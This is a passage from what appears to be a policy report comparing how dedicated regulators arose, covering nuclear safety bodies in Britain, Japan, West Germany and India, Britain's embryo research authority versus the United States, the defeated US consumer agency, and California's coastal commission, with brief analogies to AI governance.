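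The inspectorate opened in 1960 inside the Ministry of Power, according to The National Archives' *Records of the Inspectorate of Nuclear Installations and successors*. Inspectors were hard to find. David Price, a Conservative MP, warned that the country had too few trained people and said it was wrong for the Authority to monopolise the knowledge and act as "judge and jury". The government conceded that the first inspectors might have to come from the Authority.

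This inspectorate was weaker than a dedicated regulator. The minister held the licensing power, his ministry also supervised the state electricity industry, and the inspectorate had no legal existence outside the ministry. The inspectors could still be strict. In the early 1970s they stopped work on reactors at Hartlepool because one inspector was unhappy with the design of the steam generators, and the changes took nearly 18 months. Their remit grew slowly. Fuel processing, the main work at Windscale by then, came under the act in 1970. The Authority lost its exemption in the 1990s, and the atomic weapons plants lost theirs in 1997, 40 years after the fire.

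In 1975 the inspectorate moved into the Health and Safety Executive, which had a statutory basis but dealt with almost every kind of workplace. The government set up the Office for Nuclear Regulation in April 2011 as an agency of the Health and Safety Executive and planned to make it an independent statutory body by 2014, according to the website History of Occupational Safety and Health. It became one in April 2014 and now issues the site licences itself. It passes the four tests for a dedicated regulator.

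Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation opened three weeks after the Fukushima disaster, but the disaster was not the reason for its creation. Ministers had announced it in February 2011, a month before the disaster. They wanted new reactors, and a 2008 review had recommended a separate regulator, partly so that it could pay enough to recruit inspectors.

### Japan

Before 2011 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japanese reactors. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The American Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual mandate. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactor cores melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

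In August 2011, the government of Naoto Kan, of the Democratic Party of Japan, decided to take NISA out of the economy ministry. Kan's successor, Yoshihiko Noda, sent the Diet, Japan's parliament, a bill in January 2012 to create a new agency under the environment ministry. But the Democrats had lost their majority in the upper house in July 2010, eight months before the accident, and could not easily pass the bill without opposition support.

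The two main opposition parties, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and Komeito, proposed a commission with more legal independence. They objected to letting the prime minister give the regulator orders in an emergency, because they thought Kan had interfered with the response at Fukushima. Under the compromise, a five-member commission would run the regulator. It would be attached to the environment ministry but not under its orders, and the prime minister could not overrule its technical judgements. The Democrats kept a 40-year limit on a reactor's life, with one possible extension. The Diet passed the law on 20 June 2012, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority opened on 19 September, 18 months after the accident.

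Although the LDP had governed Japan for most of the years in which the country built its reactors, it asked for the more independent regulator, partly to attack Kan. An independent commission could also help supporters of nuclear power, because a public that distrusted ministers might accept the commission's judgment that a reactor could restart. Critics and supporters of American nuclear power had likewise both found reasons to back the split of 1974.

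Two official inquiries were under way while the parties negotiated. *Lessons From Fukushima* describes how Kan had set up the first under Hatamura Yōtarō, an expert on accidents, and asked it to be independent of the existing nuclear administration. The Diet appointed the second, whose ten members included a seismologist, a chemist, two doctors and a former prosecutor. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that this commission held 900 hours of hearings, visited 12 of the affected municipalities and surveyed displaced residents and plant workers.

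The commission found that NISA's relationship with TEPCO had amounted to regulatory capture. NISA had told plant owners that they didn't need to prepare for a long loss of electric power, and had then asked them to write the justification for this. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off the plant's electricity. The commission concluded that the accident was "clearly 'man-made'" and that those responsible had "effectively betrayed the nation's right to be safe from nuclear accidents".

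The commission delivered its report on 5 July (Common Dreams, *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel*, 2012), 15 days after the Diet passed the law. One of the commission's recommendations was to set out requirements for the new regulator. Kan's inquiry published its final report on 23 July. The hearings may have influenced legislators, but the legislators had settled the regulator's design before either inquiry finished.

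The Japanese public was turning against nuclear power. Pew found that the share who wanted to rely on it less rose from 44% in spring 2011 to 70% a year later. Tens of thousands of people marched in Tokyo in September 2011. The largest protests came in the summer of 2012, after Noda decided to restart two reactors at Oi. On 16 July the organisers counted 170,000 people at a rally in Tokyo, and the police counted 75,000.

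That rally took place almost four weeks after the Diet had passed the law. The crowd wanted the reactors to stay off and was not asking for a regulator, and the new authority's job was to decide which reactors could restart. The polls also asked mostly about whether reactors should restart. Public anger made it impossible for any party to defend NISA, but there is little evidence that people had a view on whether the new body should be an agency or a commission.

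In December 2012 the LDP, the major party friendliest to nuclear power, won a general election by a landslide. Most voters evidently cared more about other issues, above all the economy. The authority survived the change of government and wrote stricter standards in 2013. The first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015. In 2024 the authority formally rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. The authority has a statutory basis, its own staff and the power to keep a reactor shut, and it passes the four tests, although most of its first staff came from the old regulators.

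### West Germany

The Chernobyl reactor in the Soviet Union exploded on 26 April 1986, and within days rain brought fallout to West Germany. On 6 June, Helmut Kohl's government established a Ministry for the Environment, Nature Conservation and Reactor Safety. It took over environmental protection, nuclear safety and radiation protection from the interior ministry and nature conservation from the agriculture ministry, according to *Tschernobyl-Katastrophe führt zur Gründung des Bundesumweltministeriums*, a history page from the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt).

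The government had a practical reason to act, because nobody had been clearly in charge. The federal radiation experts recommended a limit of 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine per litre of milk, while the state of Hesse, where a Green was environment minister, set its own limit at 20. Milk within the federal recommendation could therefore contain 25 times as much radioactive iodine as Hesse allowed. According to a Bundestag paper on the accident, the federal government was to examine with the states which central powers it needed. A law that December gave it the power to set such limits for the whole country.

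The government also had an electoral reason to create the ministry. Lower Saxony, which Kohl's Christian Democrats governed, voted on 15 June, nine days after the ministry opened. The party lost its absolute majority but stayed in power with the Free Democrats by a single seat, according to *1986 Lower Saxony state election*. The new ministry could have made the difference in such a close contest, but so could many other factors. The first minister was Walter Wallmann, a Christian Democrat and mayor of Frankfurt, who left within a year to become premier of Hesse.

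After Chernobyl, most West Germans opposed building more reactors, and in August 1986 the Social Democrats called for closing all existing ones within ten years. The ministry let Kohl respond to public opinion by showing concern about nuclear safety, without meeting opponents' demand to give up nuclear power.

Germany's environment ministry, founded under public pressure, does not count as a dedicated regulator. It had its own staff and budget, but it was created by the chancellor's decree rather than by law, and a chancellor could merge or abolish it the same way. Its main task was the environment as a whole. The states still licensed and inspected the reactors on the federal government's behalf, and the minister could only give them binding instructions.

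That power affected decisions, but not always in favor of more caution. When North Rhine-Westphalia held up permits for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, the federal minister instructed the state on how to proceed. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1990 that he had the right to do so, but the utilities abandoned the project a year later.

The environment ministry has survived under chancellors of both main parties and celebrated its 40th anniversary in June 2026. No later government wanted to be the one to abolish it, which shows that political reluctance, as well as a statute, can protect a public body.

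German elections eventually affected the reactors more than the regulator. The coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that won power in 1998 passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then ordered the oldest ones shut days after the Fukushima accident in 2011, less than two weeks before an election in Baden-Württemberg. Her party lost that state to the Greens, and that summer the Bundestag voted to close every reactor by 2022. Accidents abroad changed German policy quickly in both 1986 and 2011, but the public did not demand that the states lose their licensing role in either case, and the government did not propose it.

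### India

India set up its Atomic Energy Regulatory Board in 1983 by executive order. The board reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also headed the department that built and ran the reactors. After Fukushima the government promised an independent regulator, and in September 2011 it introduced a bill for a statutory Nuclear Safety Regulatory Authority. Critics objected that the bill let ministers give the authority directions and suspend it.

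A parliamentary committee examined the bill, and in 2012 the national auditor criticised the existing board's weak legal position. The bill never came to a vote and lapsed in 2014, when the lower house's term ended. Nuclear power drew plenty of protest in those years, including a months-long campaign in Tamil Nadu against the new plant at Kudankulam. But the campaigners wanted to stop the plant rather than create a new regulator, and no known national poll asked whether India needed one.

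The second attempt was much faster. The cabinet approved a new bill, known by the acronym SHANTI, on 12 December 2025, and Jitendra Singh, the minister of state for atomic energy, tabled it three days later. It replaced the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 and the nuclear liability law of 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *India's atomic energy bill tabled in parliament* (2025). The lower house passed it by voice vote on 17 December, after opposition members had unsuccessfully asked for a committee to examine it and had walked out, as World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* (2025) reports. The upper house passed it within a day, and the act took effect on 21 December, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*.

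The government's main aim was to build reactors. It wants to raise nuclear capacity from about 8.8 gigawatts to 100 by 2047 and expects private firms to provide much of the money. The act lets them into the industry under licence but reserves the most sensitive work, such as that involving highly enriched uranium, for the state. The Press Information Bureau's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India* (2025), a government explainer, lists the regulator's new statutory status among the act's benefits.

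The board's statutory status was partly meant to give developers, lenders and insurers more confidence, according to Indian Infrastructure's *A New Approach*. Private owners need to know that the rules will not change with an official's order, and they have reason to worry about a regulator that answers to their state-owned competitor. The act moved the board from an executive to a legislative basis, as King Stubb & Kasiva's *SHANTI Act 2025 nuclear energy law* explains. The board's independence will still depend on who appoints its members and controls its budget, and critics raised similar concerns in 2011.

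Fukushima had some effect, since the bill of 2011 put the idea of a statutory regulator on the government's agenda and officials had 14 years to get used to it. But the disaster alone did not get the idea through parliament, even when memories of it were fresh, whereas a later plan to attract private capital did so in under two weeks.

### Accidents abroad, drafters and elections

| | Accident | Public opinion | Who designed the new body | Result | Time from the accident |
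|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Windscale, at home | Concern, but no known poll | Ministers and officials | Inspectorate inside a ministry, under an act | 21 months to the act |
| Japan | Fukushima, at home | Majority for less nuclear power; mass protests | Government and opposition parties together | Independent commission, by act | 15 months to the act, 18 to the opening |
| West Germany | Chernobyl, abroad | Majority against new reactors | Chancellor's government | Ministry, without an act | 41 days |
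| India | Fukushima, abroad | Local protests; no known poll on a regulator | Government | Statutory basis for an existing board | 14 years and 9 months |

Chernobyl led to a new body in West Germany because Kohl could set one up without a vote. India's government responded to Fukushima nearly as promptly, introducing a bill after six months, but the bill did not get the parliamentary time it needed to pass. These few cases suggest that a disaster in another country can lead to a new body if a head of government can create it alone, but is less likely to lead to a new law. Governments worried about AI have acted much as Kohl did, setting up institutes and committees that they could announce at once.

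In Britain and India, the executive drafted the law and protected its own interests. Britain exempted its Atomic Energy Authority, and India tied the regulator to an expansion of the industry. In Japan, the opposition had enough votes in one house to rewrite the government's plan, and the resulting regulator is the strongest of the four founded in response to an accident. It is unclear whether opposition parties usually want a stronger regulator. They have less to lose from its independence because they don't expect to direct it themselves in the near future, but Japan's LDP, which had been in opposition, returned to office three months after the Nuclear Regulation Authority opened.

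Voters in the four countries never had to choose between a party that promised a nuclear regulator and one that refused it. The election that mattered most to the Japanese law took place before the accident and was fought over other issues. In Germany, an upcoming election probably hurried the government, and Kohl chose the response that did him the least political damage. India's 2014 election ended the first bill only because unfinished bills do not carry over to a new house.

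## Why Britain created an embryo research regulator and the United States did not

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born healthy in Britain in 1978. No accident later discredited the technique, but Britain still passed an act in 1990 that created a dedicated regulator for fertility clinics and embryo research, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The United States has no such body, although American experts recommended the same main limit on embryo research five years before British experts did. The most likely reason is that Parliament came close to banning embryo research, which made a regulator attractive to British researchers, while American clinics never faced a comparable threat.

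### The Warnock Committee

Critics of Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 were gaining influence when Louise Brown was born, and many people came to see embryo research as part of the abortion dispute. Conservative members of the House of Lords asked for an inquiry. In 1982 Margaret Thatcher's government appointed a committee of sixteen, including doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, the committee took evidence from about 300 individuals and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public, but never published this evidence or explained how it used it.

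*Regulating Reproductive Genetics* (Riley and Merrill, 2005), a comparison of British and American policy, describes the Warnock committee as aiming for legislation from the start. Its members were convinced that some regulation was necessary and spent their time on how to make it possible. Warnock thought they should go into moral philosophy only as far as they needed to draft a law.

The committee's report of July 1984 proposed a licensing authority, set up by law and independent of the government, the health service and research institutions. Its chair would come from outside medicine and science. The authority would license fertility clinics and every research project on embryos, and no one could do research on an embryo more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about 14 days, the first sign of the body's layout appears, a line of cells called the primitive streak.

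### A ban that ran out of time

When the Lords and the Commons debated the report that autumn, most speakers opposed embryo research altogether. In December, Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, presented a private member's bill (one introduced by an individual MP rather than the government) that would have banned creating or using human embryos for any purpose except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. Its sponsors came from several parties (Hansard, 1984). On 15 February 1985 the Commons voted for it by 238 to 66 at its second reading, the first vote on a bill's principle. According to The Spectator's *Notes* (1985), this had probably destroyed the chance of a comprehensive law based on Warnock's report.

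Private members' bills get only a few Fridays a year, so opponents can defeat one by using up the time. The government could have given Powell's bill more time, but it was divided. The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985) reported that the chief whip, the Leader of the House and the Conservative Party chairman had voted for the bill, while most of the Cabinet abstained.

Andrew Bowden, a Conservative who had won a ballot for debating time, planned to propose on 7 June that Powell's bill get unlimited time. But MPs first debated a by-election in Wales, which takes up 25,580 words in Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 7 June 1985* (1985), and then presented petitions, including two from fertility patients worried about the bill. Bowden rose at 2.15 p.m. (Hansard, 1985), 15 minutes before the usual end of Friday business, and the bill never completed its stages. Ken Hargreaves, an MP who tried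 again in 1986, complained, according to Hansard, that bills with "a huge majority" were failing "because of the tactics of the minority".

Most MPs who voted in 1985 wanted to ban embryo research, but parliamentary procedure stopped them. If Bowden had been able to speak that morning, Britain might well have banned it instead of creating a regulator.

### Why researchers wanted a regulator

Within a week of the hostile Lords debate, officials at the Medical Research Council, which funds research with public money, were discussing how to prevent a ban. Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, quote an internal memo that suggested a voluntary licensing scheme run jointly with the professional body for obstetricians, whose president also wanted a joint initiative. According to the memo, Norman Fowler, the minister responsible,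 was worried about pressure for a moratorium and thinking of asking for self-regulation.

The two bodies set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985. Applicants had to explain why they could not get the same information from animals and show that their work was relevant to medical problems such as infertility or genetic disease, according to *Species Choice and Model Use*. The authority had no statutory basis and could not punish a scientist who ignored it, but it gave researchers a working version of Warnock's scheme to show MPs.

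Researchers also lobbied. In their memo, they had called for urgent action "while public opinion is still being formed", and in November 1985 they founded a campaign group, Progress, with the support of disability charities. Progress mainly argued that doctors would one day be able to test IVF embryos and implant only those free of a serious inherited disease, but that they first needed research to make the test safe. A briefing it sent to every MP in January 1988 had five lines on infertility treatment and 28 on "preventing handicap".

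Powell weakened his own side by approving of tests on embryos meant for implantation, which led some anti-abortion campaigners to withdraw their support for his bill. According to Hansard's *Unborn Children (Protection) Bill*, a minister also told him that the bill would prevent the research needed to make such tests safe. Martin Johnson, one of the two historians of this episode, was a leading campaigner for research, so he may overrate the campaign's influence, though the account draws heavily on archives and parliamentary records.

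The campaigners' argument raised public support in at least one poll. In April 1985 Marplan, polling for Middlesex Polytechnic, found that 32% supported embryo research. Support rose to 51% when people were asked about research that would help eliminate genetic diseases, as nearly half of the opponents changed their minds. If all of that rise came from opponents, about 40% were against research at first and more than a quarter were undecided. The second question mentioned a benefit but no drawback. A pollster working for Powell's allies could have asked about the destruction of embryos and would probably have got a very different figure.

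Evidence on how opinion changed later in the decade is less precise. *The Embryo Research Debate* (Mulkay 1997) describes how many ordinary people condemned the research at first. *Fertile ground for debate*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, says that the government "dragged its feet" until opinion in Parliament and among the public had shifted. Ipsos' *Seven In Ten Members Of The Public Support The Use Of Embryos* later found that about 70% supported embryo research into serious diseases and fertility. Wording still affected responses, however. *What Does the British Public Think About Human-Animal Hybrid Embryos?* reports that people tended to oppose research on hybrid embryos until a pollster mentioned medical advances.

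None of these polls included a question on whether Britain should have a licensing authority. The public was divided over whether the research should happen at all, and politicians and researchers offered the regulator as a compromise.

### The act of 1990

Parliament could act quickly on Warnock's proposals when nobody objected. It banned commercial surrogacy agencies in 1985 with what a speaker in Hansard (1990) remembered as "unanimous agreement". The licensing authority took six years because it was tied to permitting embryo research.

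On 23 April 1990 MPs rejected an amendment to remove permission for embryo research from the government's bill. The free vote was 366 to 195, according to *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, a page by The Christian Institute, a campaign group. Compared with 1985, 43 fewer MPs voted for a ban and 300 more voted against one. Much of the change therefore seems to have come from MPs who had stayed away in 1985 or had not yet entered Parliament, rather than from MPs who changed their minds.

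Five days before the vote, a team at Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancies after embryo testing. Its leader, Robert Winston, thought this had decisively changed opinion in Parliament. It probably helped, since the researchers' promise was no longer hypothetical, but MPs had made the same argument before. In February 1985, 10 of the 11 MPs who spoke for research talked about genetic disease, and their side lost heavily.

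The plan for a regulator also won votes. *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff at embryo-testing clinics, calls the HFEA crucial to the act's passage because it made research publicly accountable. An MP who disliked embryo research but did not want to ban it could vote for licences and a 14-day limit.

The act became law in November 1990, and the HFEA took over licensing in 1991. The HFEA licenses and inspects IVF clinics and embryo research throughout the country and passes the four tests for a dedicated regulator. Parliament wrote the 14-day limit into the act, so the regulator could not relax it. The act allowed research only on infertility, contraception and congenital disease until ministers added further purposes by order in December 2000.

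### The United States

Some American legislators wanted a regulator for medical research even before the first IVF birth. In 1973, after scandals over experiments on patients without their consent, a Senate committee proposed a permanent commission that would write the rules for research on people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, wanted a purely advisory body, and Congress agreed in 1974.

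Federal rules then required an Ethics Advisory Board to approve any government-funded IVF research. In 1979 the board found embryo research acceptable up to 14 days after fertilisation. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* traces today's international limit to both this board and Warnock's committee.

Americans approved of IVF by two to one in a 1978 Gallup poll of 1,500 adults, although a Harris poll found that more respondents preferred infertile couples to adopt. But when the health department published the board's report for comment, it received more than 13,000 letters, most of them negative and many apparently from organised campaigns. The next secretary did not pursue the matter. The board lapsed in 1980 and the Reagan administration did not revive it. The rule requiring the board's approval stayed in force until 1993, so the government could not fund IVF research for more than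 a decade.

Once Congress had repealed the rule, the NIH appointed an expert panel on embryo research. In 1994 the panel recommended federal funding for some of this research. A bare majority also accepted creating embryos for research in some circumstances, which a Washington Post editorial called "a step too far". The White House told the NIH's director to repudiate the report, and he refused. Democrats lost control of Congress that November, and on 2 December President Clinton barred federal money for creating embryos for research. The next Congress barred federal money for any research that destroys embryos, and later Congresses renewed the ban.

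These decisions did not apply to private clinics. A 1992 act requires clinics to report their success rates, but it sets no penalty for not reporting and bars the federal agency that runs the scheme from using it to supervise medical practice. The FDA has claimed authority over cloning and a few other techniques, but Riley and Merrill found that the legal basis for this claim was untested. American scientists follow the 14-day limit as part of an international consensus among researchers, according to the Baker Institute (2022).

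American polls offer little evidence that the public wanted a regulator. Riley and Merrill found the results from 1978 and 2004 remarkably similar, with many people welcoming the technology, many fearing it and some doing both. Politicians cited whichever figures suited them. In a 2006 Senate debate described by The New Atlantis, Dianne Feinstein said that 72% of Americans supported stem cell research, and Sam Brownback said that a large majority opposed all human cloning. Both claims could be true, but neither shows who Americans thought should inspect fertility clinics.

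### Germany

Germany's law of 1990 made misuse of embryos a crime. Doctors could create no more than three at a time and had to implant them all in the woman who had supplied the eggs (Jasanoff 2005, *In the democracies of DNA*). The law also banned surrogacy and the genetic testing of embryos. It was based on a Constitutional Court ruling that an embryo has full human dignity from the moment egg and sperm fuse.

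German law gives a regulator little to decide, since there are no embryo research projects to license and no spare embryos to dispute. In 2002 the Bundestag allowed scientists to import stem cells taken from very early embryos, if the cells had been created abroad before a set date. Germany shows that a country can strictly control a technology without a dedicated regulator.

| | Britain | United States | Germany |
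|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo research | Legal up to 14 days, with a licence | Legal in most places with private money; no federal funds | A crime |
| Fertility clinics | Need a licence; inspected | Must report success rates, with no penalty | Bound by strict criminal law |
| Who decides in doubtful cases | HFEA | Mostly doctors and patients | Courts and legislators |

### Abortion, majorities and commissions

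Abortion politics explains much of the American record. The advisory commission that Congress created in 1974 worked in a quiet period after *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling that established a right to abortion, and its advice on fetal research became federal regulation within months. By 1985 both sides of the abortion debate were so suspicious that a new congressional ethics committee never started work. But abortion politics also shaped the British debate and nearly led to a ban there. In the United States, abortion politics explains the lack of federal money better than the lack of rules for clinics. States traditionally regulate doctors, and the fertility doctors' professional society opposed a "bureaucratic one-size fits all approach".

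Riley and Merrill credit the British act mainly to political commitment and the government's control of Parliament. That control mattered mainly because it let ministers set the timetable, since the decisive vote in 1990 was a free vote. Ministers gave Powell's bill no extra time in 1985 and introduced their own when they had a better chance of winning. In the United States, Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 1993 and 1994 but didn't create a regulator. The 1994 panel's report dealt with research funding and suggested at most a review board that would last three years.

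Warnock's committee probably had more standing than the American panel, which included no opponent of embryo research. But Parliament at first rejected Warnock's compromise, so her committee's prestige cannot have been enough to create a regulator. The committee mainly contributed a finished design, which MPs could adopt once they wanted something between a ban and no rules. Curtis's plan for an aviation agency gave Congress a ready design in the same way in 1958.

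Jasanoff attributes the difference to national habits, with Americans leaving new technology to the market, Britons to experts and Germans to legal principle. The outcomes fit this pattern. But in 1985 the Commons backed a ban close to Germany's by more than three to one, so British habits did not make a regulator inevitable.

The remaining explanation is the threat to the researchers themselves. Powell's ban would have applied to all researchers, whoever funded them, so British scientists could escape it only by persuading Parliament to accept something milder. The American restrictions applied only to federal money, so private clinics could carry on as before and had no reason to ask for a regulator. Public hostility to embryo research helped create the British regulator, but mainly by making the threat of a ban credible. Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence could have the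 same effect on AI companies only if they believed it might pass, and neither chamber of Congress has voted for it.

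## Popular agencies: one that Congress refused and two that California voters created

British embryo researchers accepted a regulator because they feared a ban. American companies faced no comparable threat in the 1970s, when Congress considered creating a consumer agency, and they fought it for years. Harris polls found that the public favoured the agency two to one, but the House of Representatives rejected it in February 1978. California's voters can pass laws themselves, and they created a coastal regulator in 1972 and a privacy regulator in 2020.

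### An advocate for consumers

In the 1970s, federal regulators set airline routes and fares and decided many other matters. Companies sent lawyers to argue their side, but consumers usually had no one to represent them. The proposed agency would have argued for consumers before these regulators and in the courts. Under the bill in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Agency for Consumer Protection* (1977), it would also have collected complaints, supported product research, and reported to Congress each year on how well federal consumer programmes worked.

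The agency would have had a statutory basis and its own staff, but it would not have met all four tests for a dedicated regulator because it could not have licensed, stopped or fined anyone. Jacob Javits, a Republican senator who backed it, wrote in a statement for the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *The Consumer Protection Act of 1977* (1977) that it could not become "a regulatory agency in any sense of the word". Companies fought the proposal despite the agency's limited powers.

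Between 1970 and 1975 a bill for such an agency passed one house or the other five times.

| Congress | Senate | House | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–70 | Passed, 74–4 | Did not pass | House |
| 1971–72 | Filibuster | Passed, 344–44 | Senate |
| 1973–74 | Filibuster | Passed, 293–94 | Senate |
| 1975–76 | Passed | Passed, 208–199 | President Ford threatened a veto |
| 1977–78 | No vote | Rejected, 189–227 | House |

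Most of these votes are in a May 1977 brief by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the agency. The 1974 vote is from *Consumer Protection Legislation*, a White House memo (Needham, 1975), and the final vote is from Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress*.

The first two majorities look overwhelming, but they came in different Congresses, so they did not produce a law. In 1972 supporters tried three times to end the Senate filibuster and narrowly missed the two-thirds they needed, according to *Nixon and Big Business Block Consumer Bills* (1972), a column on the website of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. The column says that the White House then refused even the House's version, which it had earlier approved.

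Among members who voted yes or no, support in the House fell from 89% in 1971 to 76% in 1974, 51% in 1975 and 45% in 1978. In some of the earlier votes, members could also please consumers by voting yes and rely on Ford to veto the bill. Carter (1977), in *Consumer Agency Legislation*, told consumer groups that Congress had been more willing to support the bill when a president had promised to veto it. Once Carter was waiting to sign it, a yes vote could help create the agency, and companies had more reason to punish members who voted for it.

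### The business campaign and its poll

In 1975 the Opinion Research Corporation of Princeton polled more than 2,000 people about the agency on behalf of a business group, but sources disagree about which one. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of the Results of the Business Roundtable Poll* (1975) names the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies. Mark Green, who led Nader's lobbying group, credited the poll to the US Chamber of Commerce in a February 1978 Washington Post article, which the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2022) reposted. Green was on the losing side and blamed business for the defeat, but he gives the fullest account of the campaign, including part of the poll's key question.

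| Poll | What people had to judge | For the agency | Against it, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, reported by Green | The bill to create a consumer advocate | 55% | 28% |
| Opinion Research Corporation, 1975 | An "additional consumer protection agency on top of all the other agencies", or improving the existing ones | 13% | 75% |
| The same poll, once people heard that the agency would cost $60 million over three years | The new agency | Not reported | About 80% |

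The business figures come from Green and from the editorials in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Consumer Protection Agency* (1975), a White House file. The Library of Congress judged the survey biased, according to Green. The words "additional" and "on top of" do encourage people to answer no. The cost also sounds larger than the actual $20 million a year, or about nine cents per American.

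However, it was reasonable to ask people to choose between a new agency and better work by the old ones. Congress faced the same choice, because Ford had asked existing agencies to represent consumers. Many people may well have liked the idea of a consumer agency and still preferred improving the existing ones. Surveys on an AI agency rarely include the option of improving existing agencies instead.

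Newspapers simplified the result further. The Montclair Times in New Jersey reported that 75% had rejected a new agency, although they had only preferred an alternative. Two other small papers, in New Jersey and New York, printed almost the same paragraph about the poll within about a week of each other. That supports Green's claim that ten newspapers around the country ran identical hostile editorials. Green also reports that the Business Roundtable later hired a firm to send ready-made editorials and cartoons to 3,800 newspapers, which used them about 2,000 times without naming a business lobby as the source.

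Businesses had paid for a poll, and newspapers had repeated its results. In July 1975 General Motors sent the White House a packet of editorials opposing the agency, as a sign of what the public thought, and predicted that the people would back the president (General Motors, 1975).

### Other reasons for the defeat

The morning after the vote, the National Association of Manufacturers told its members that business deserved "all the credit". Haynes Johnson quoted the message in an article copied from Common Dreams (2023). Green and Nader also held business responsible. Both sides had a motive to exaggerate the influence of business, since a lobby has to impress the firms that pay for it and the losers would rather blame money than their own arguments or tactics.

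Money is the weaker part of the explanation. Nader charged in *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat* that business contributions bought or leased votes. According to Green's figures, companies' political action committees gave congressional candidates $937,000 in 1977, slightly more than the $844,000 from labour. Split equally, the companies' money would have been about $2,200 per House member. But the company total leaves out gifts from individual executives, and two undecided members said they had recently raised $20,000 to $40,000 from small business groups.

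Fear of a challenger probably mattered more. One Florida member told Nader that he had no objection to the bill but was afraid the Chamber of Commerce would run someone against him in the primary. Tom Foley, a Democrat who chaired the House Agriculture Committee, had voted for earlier versions but came out against the bill in 1977, three days after a strong conservative won a special election in Seattle, in his home state. John Anderson, a Republican leader, changed sides after he learned that his party's right wing was trying to defeat him. Green thinks these two defections doomed the bill because they made opposing it respectable for moderates in close districts.

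Members were responding to a wider distrust of government. Several admitted that they liked the bill but did not want to explain hundreds of times at home why the new office wasn't "just more government". Opponents compared the office with the workplace safety agency, which had a budget of $136 million and could give businesses orders, while the consumer office would have had $15 million and no such power. Nick Rahall, a West Virginia Democrat, explained his opposition in a press release from his office (1978), saying "Government should be made better, not bigger". Johnson partly blamed Carter, who as a candidate had made some of the arguments that defeated his own bill.

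There was also a serious objection to the agency itself. One administrator would have spoken for all consumers, who often want different things. A buyer worried about safety might want the government to require airbags, while a buyer short of money might not want to pay for them, and an administrator who argued for one would be arguing against the other. Supporters could answer that companies already had their say on such questions and that the regulator, not the administrator, would make the decision.

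House leaders publicly supported the bill but missed the best moment to vote on it. They expected to lose the vote due in November 1977 and took the bill off the calendar, although a compromise had won 14 new supporters and Nader's groups were running the campaign described in The Harvard Crimson's *Consumers Rain Nickels on Congress*. Green names ten members who, in the week before the vote was due, promised to vote yes but did not do so in February, and two supporters who had left the House by then. With all twelve, the bill would have had 201 votes, and at least 217 members would still have been opposed. The delay probably lost the bill some votes, but it can explain the defeat only if others would have followed the twelve.

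Nobody seems to have measured how much voters cared about the agency. The members of Congress Green describes worried about attacks from the right for voting yes, and none feared losing a seat for voting no, which suggests that the agency mattered little to the voters who supported it. The many consumers each stood to gain a little, while the few companies made the bill a test of whether a member was a friend of business.

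### What changed by 2010

In 2010 Congress founded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which can write rules for lenders, inspect them and fine them. The Consumer Federation of America's *Poll Results Show Strong Support for a Consumer Financial Protection Agency* (2010) reported 62% for the bureau and 34% against. That is 65% of people with an opinion, compared with 66% in the Harris survey of the 1970s. In a rival poll that The American Prospect criticised, people again had to choose between a new agency and improving the existing system, and they preferred the existing system by 69% to 24%. With either kind of question, opinion was much the same as in the 1970s. Democrats held the presidency and both houses in both 1978 and 2010, so unified control alone cannot explain why Congress created only the bureau. But more than a hundred House Democrats voted against the consumer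 agency, and only 19 voted against the 2010 act, which reformed much of the financial system. The 2008 crisis had discredited the bank regulators that opponents wanted to rely on, and it made siding with the banks hard to defend to voters. In a Chamber of Commerce poll described in The Nation's *The Chamber’s Dishonest CFPB Poll*, 68% of Americans had not heard of the bureau or knew little about it.

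### California's coast, 1972

For several years, California's legislature considered bills to control building on the coast but passed none. Conservation groups then collected enough signatures to put Proposition 20 on the November 1972 ballot. Oil companies, utilities and landowners paid for most of the campaign against it and far outspent its supporters, but it passed with 55% of the vote.

The measure created a state commission and six regional ones, which could block construction within 1,000 yards of the shore by denying a permit. The commissions had to draw up a plan for the coast, and their authority would expire after the legislature's 1976 session. Facing that deadline, legislators passed the Coastal Act in 1976, which made the state commission permanent. Although they had refused to create a coastal regulator from scratch, they were willing to keep one that already had staff, offices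 and a plan.

Because the legislature created the permanent commission by an ordinary act, later politicians have had more control over it. George Deukmejian won the governorship in 1982 after promising to abolish the commission. He could not persuade the legislature to do so, and instead cut the commission's budget and staff.

### California's privacy agency, 2020

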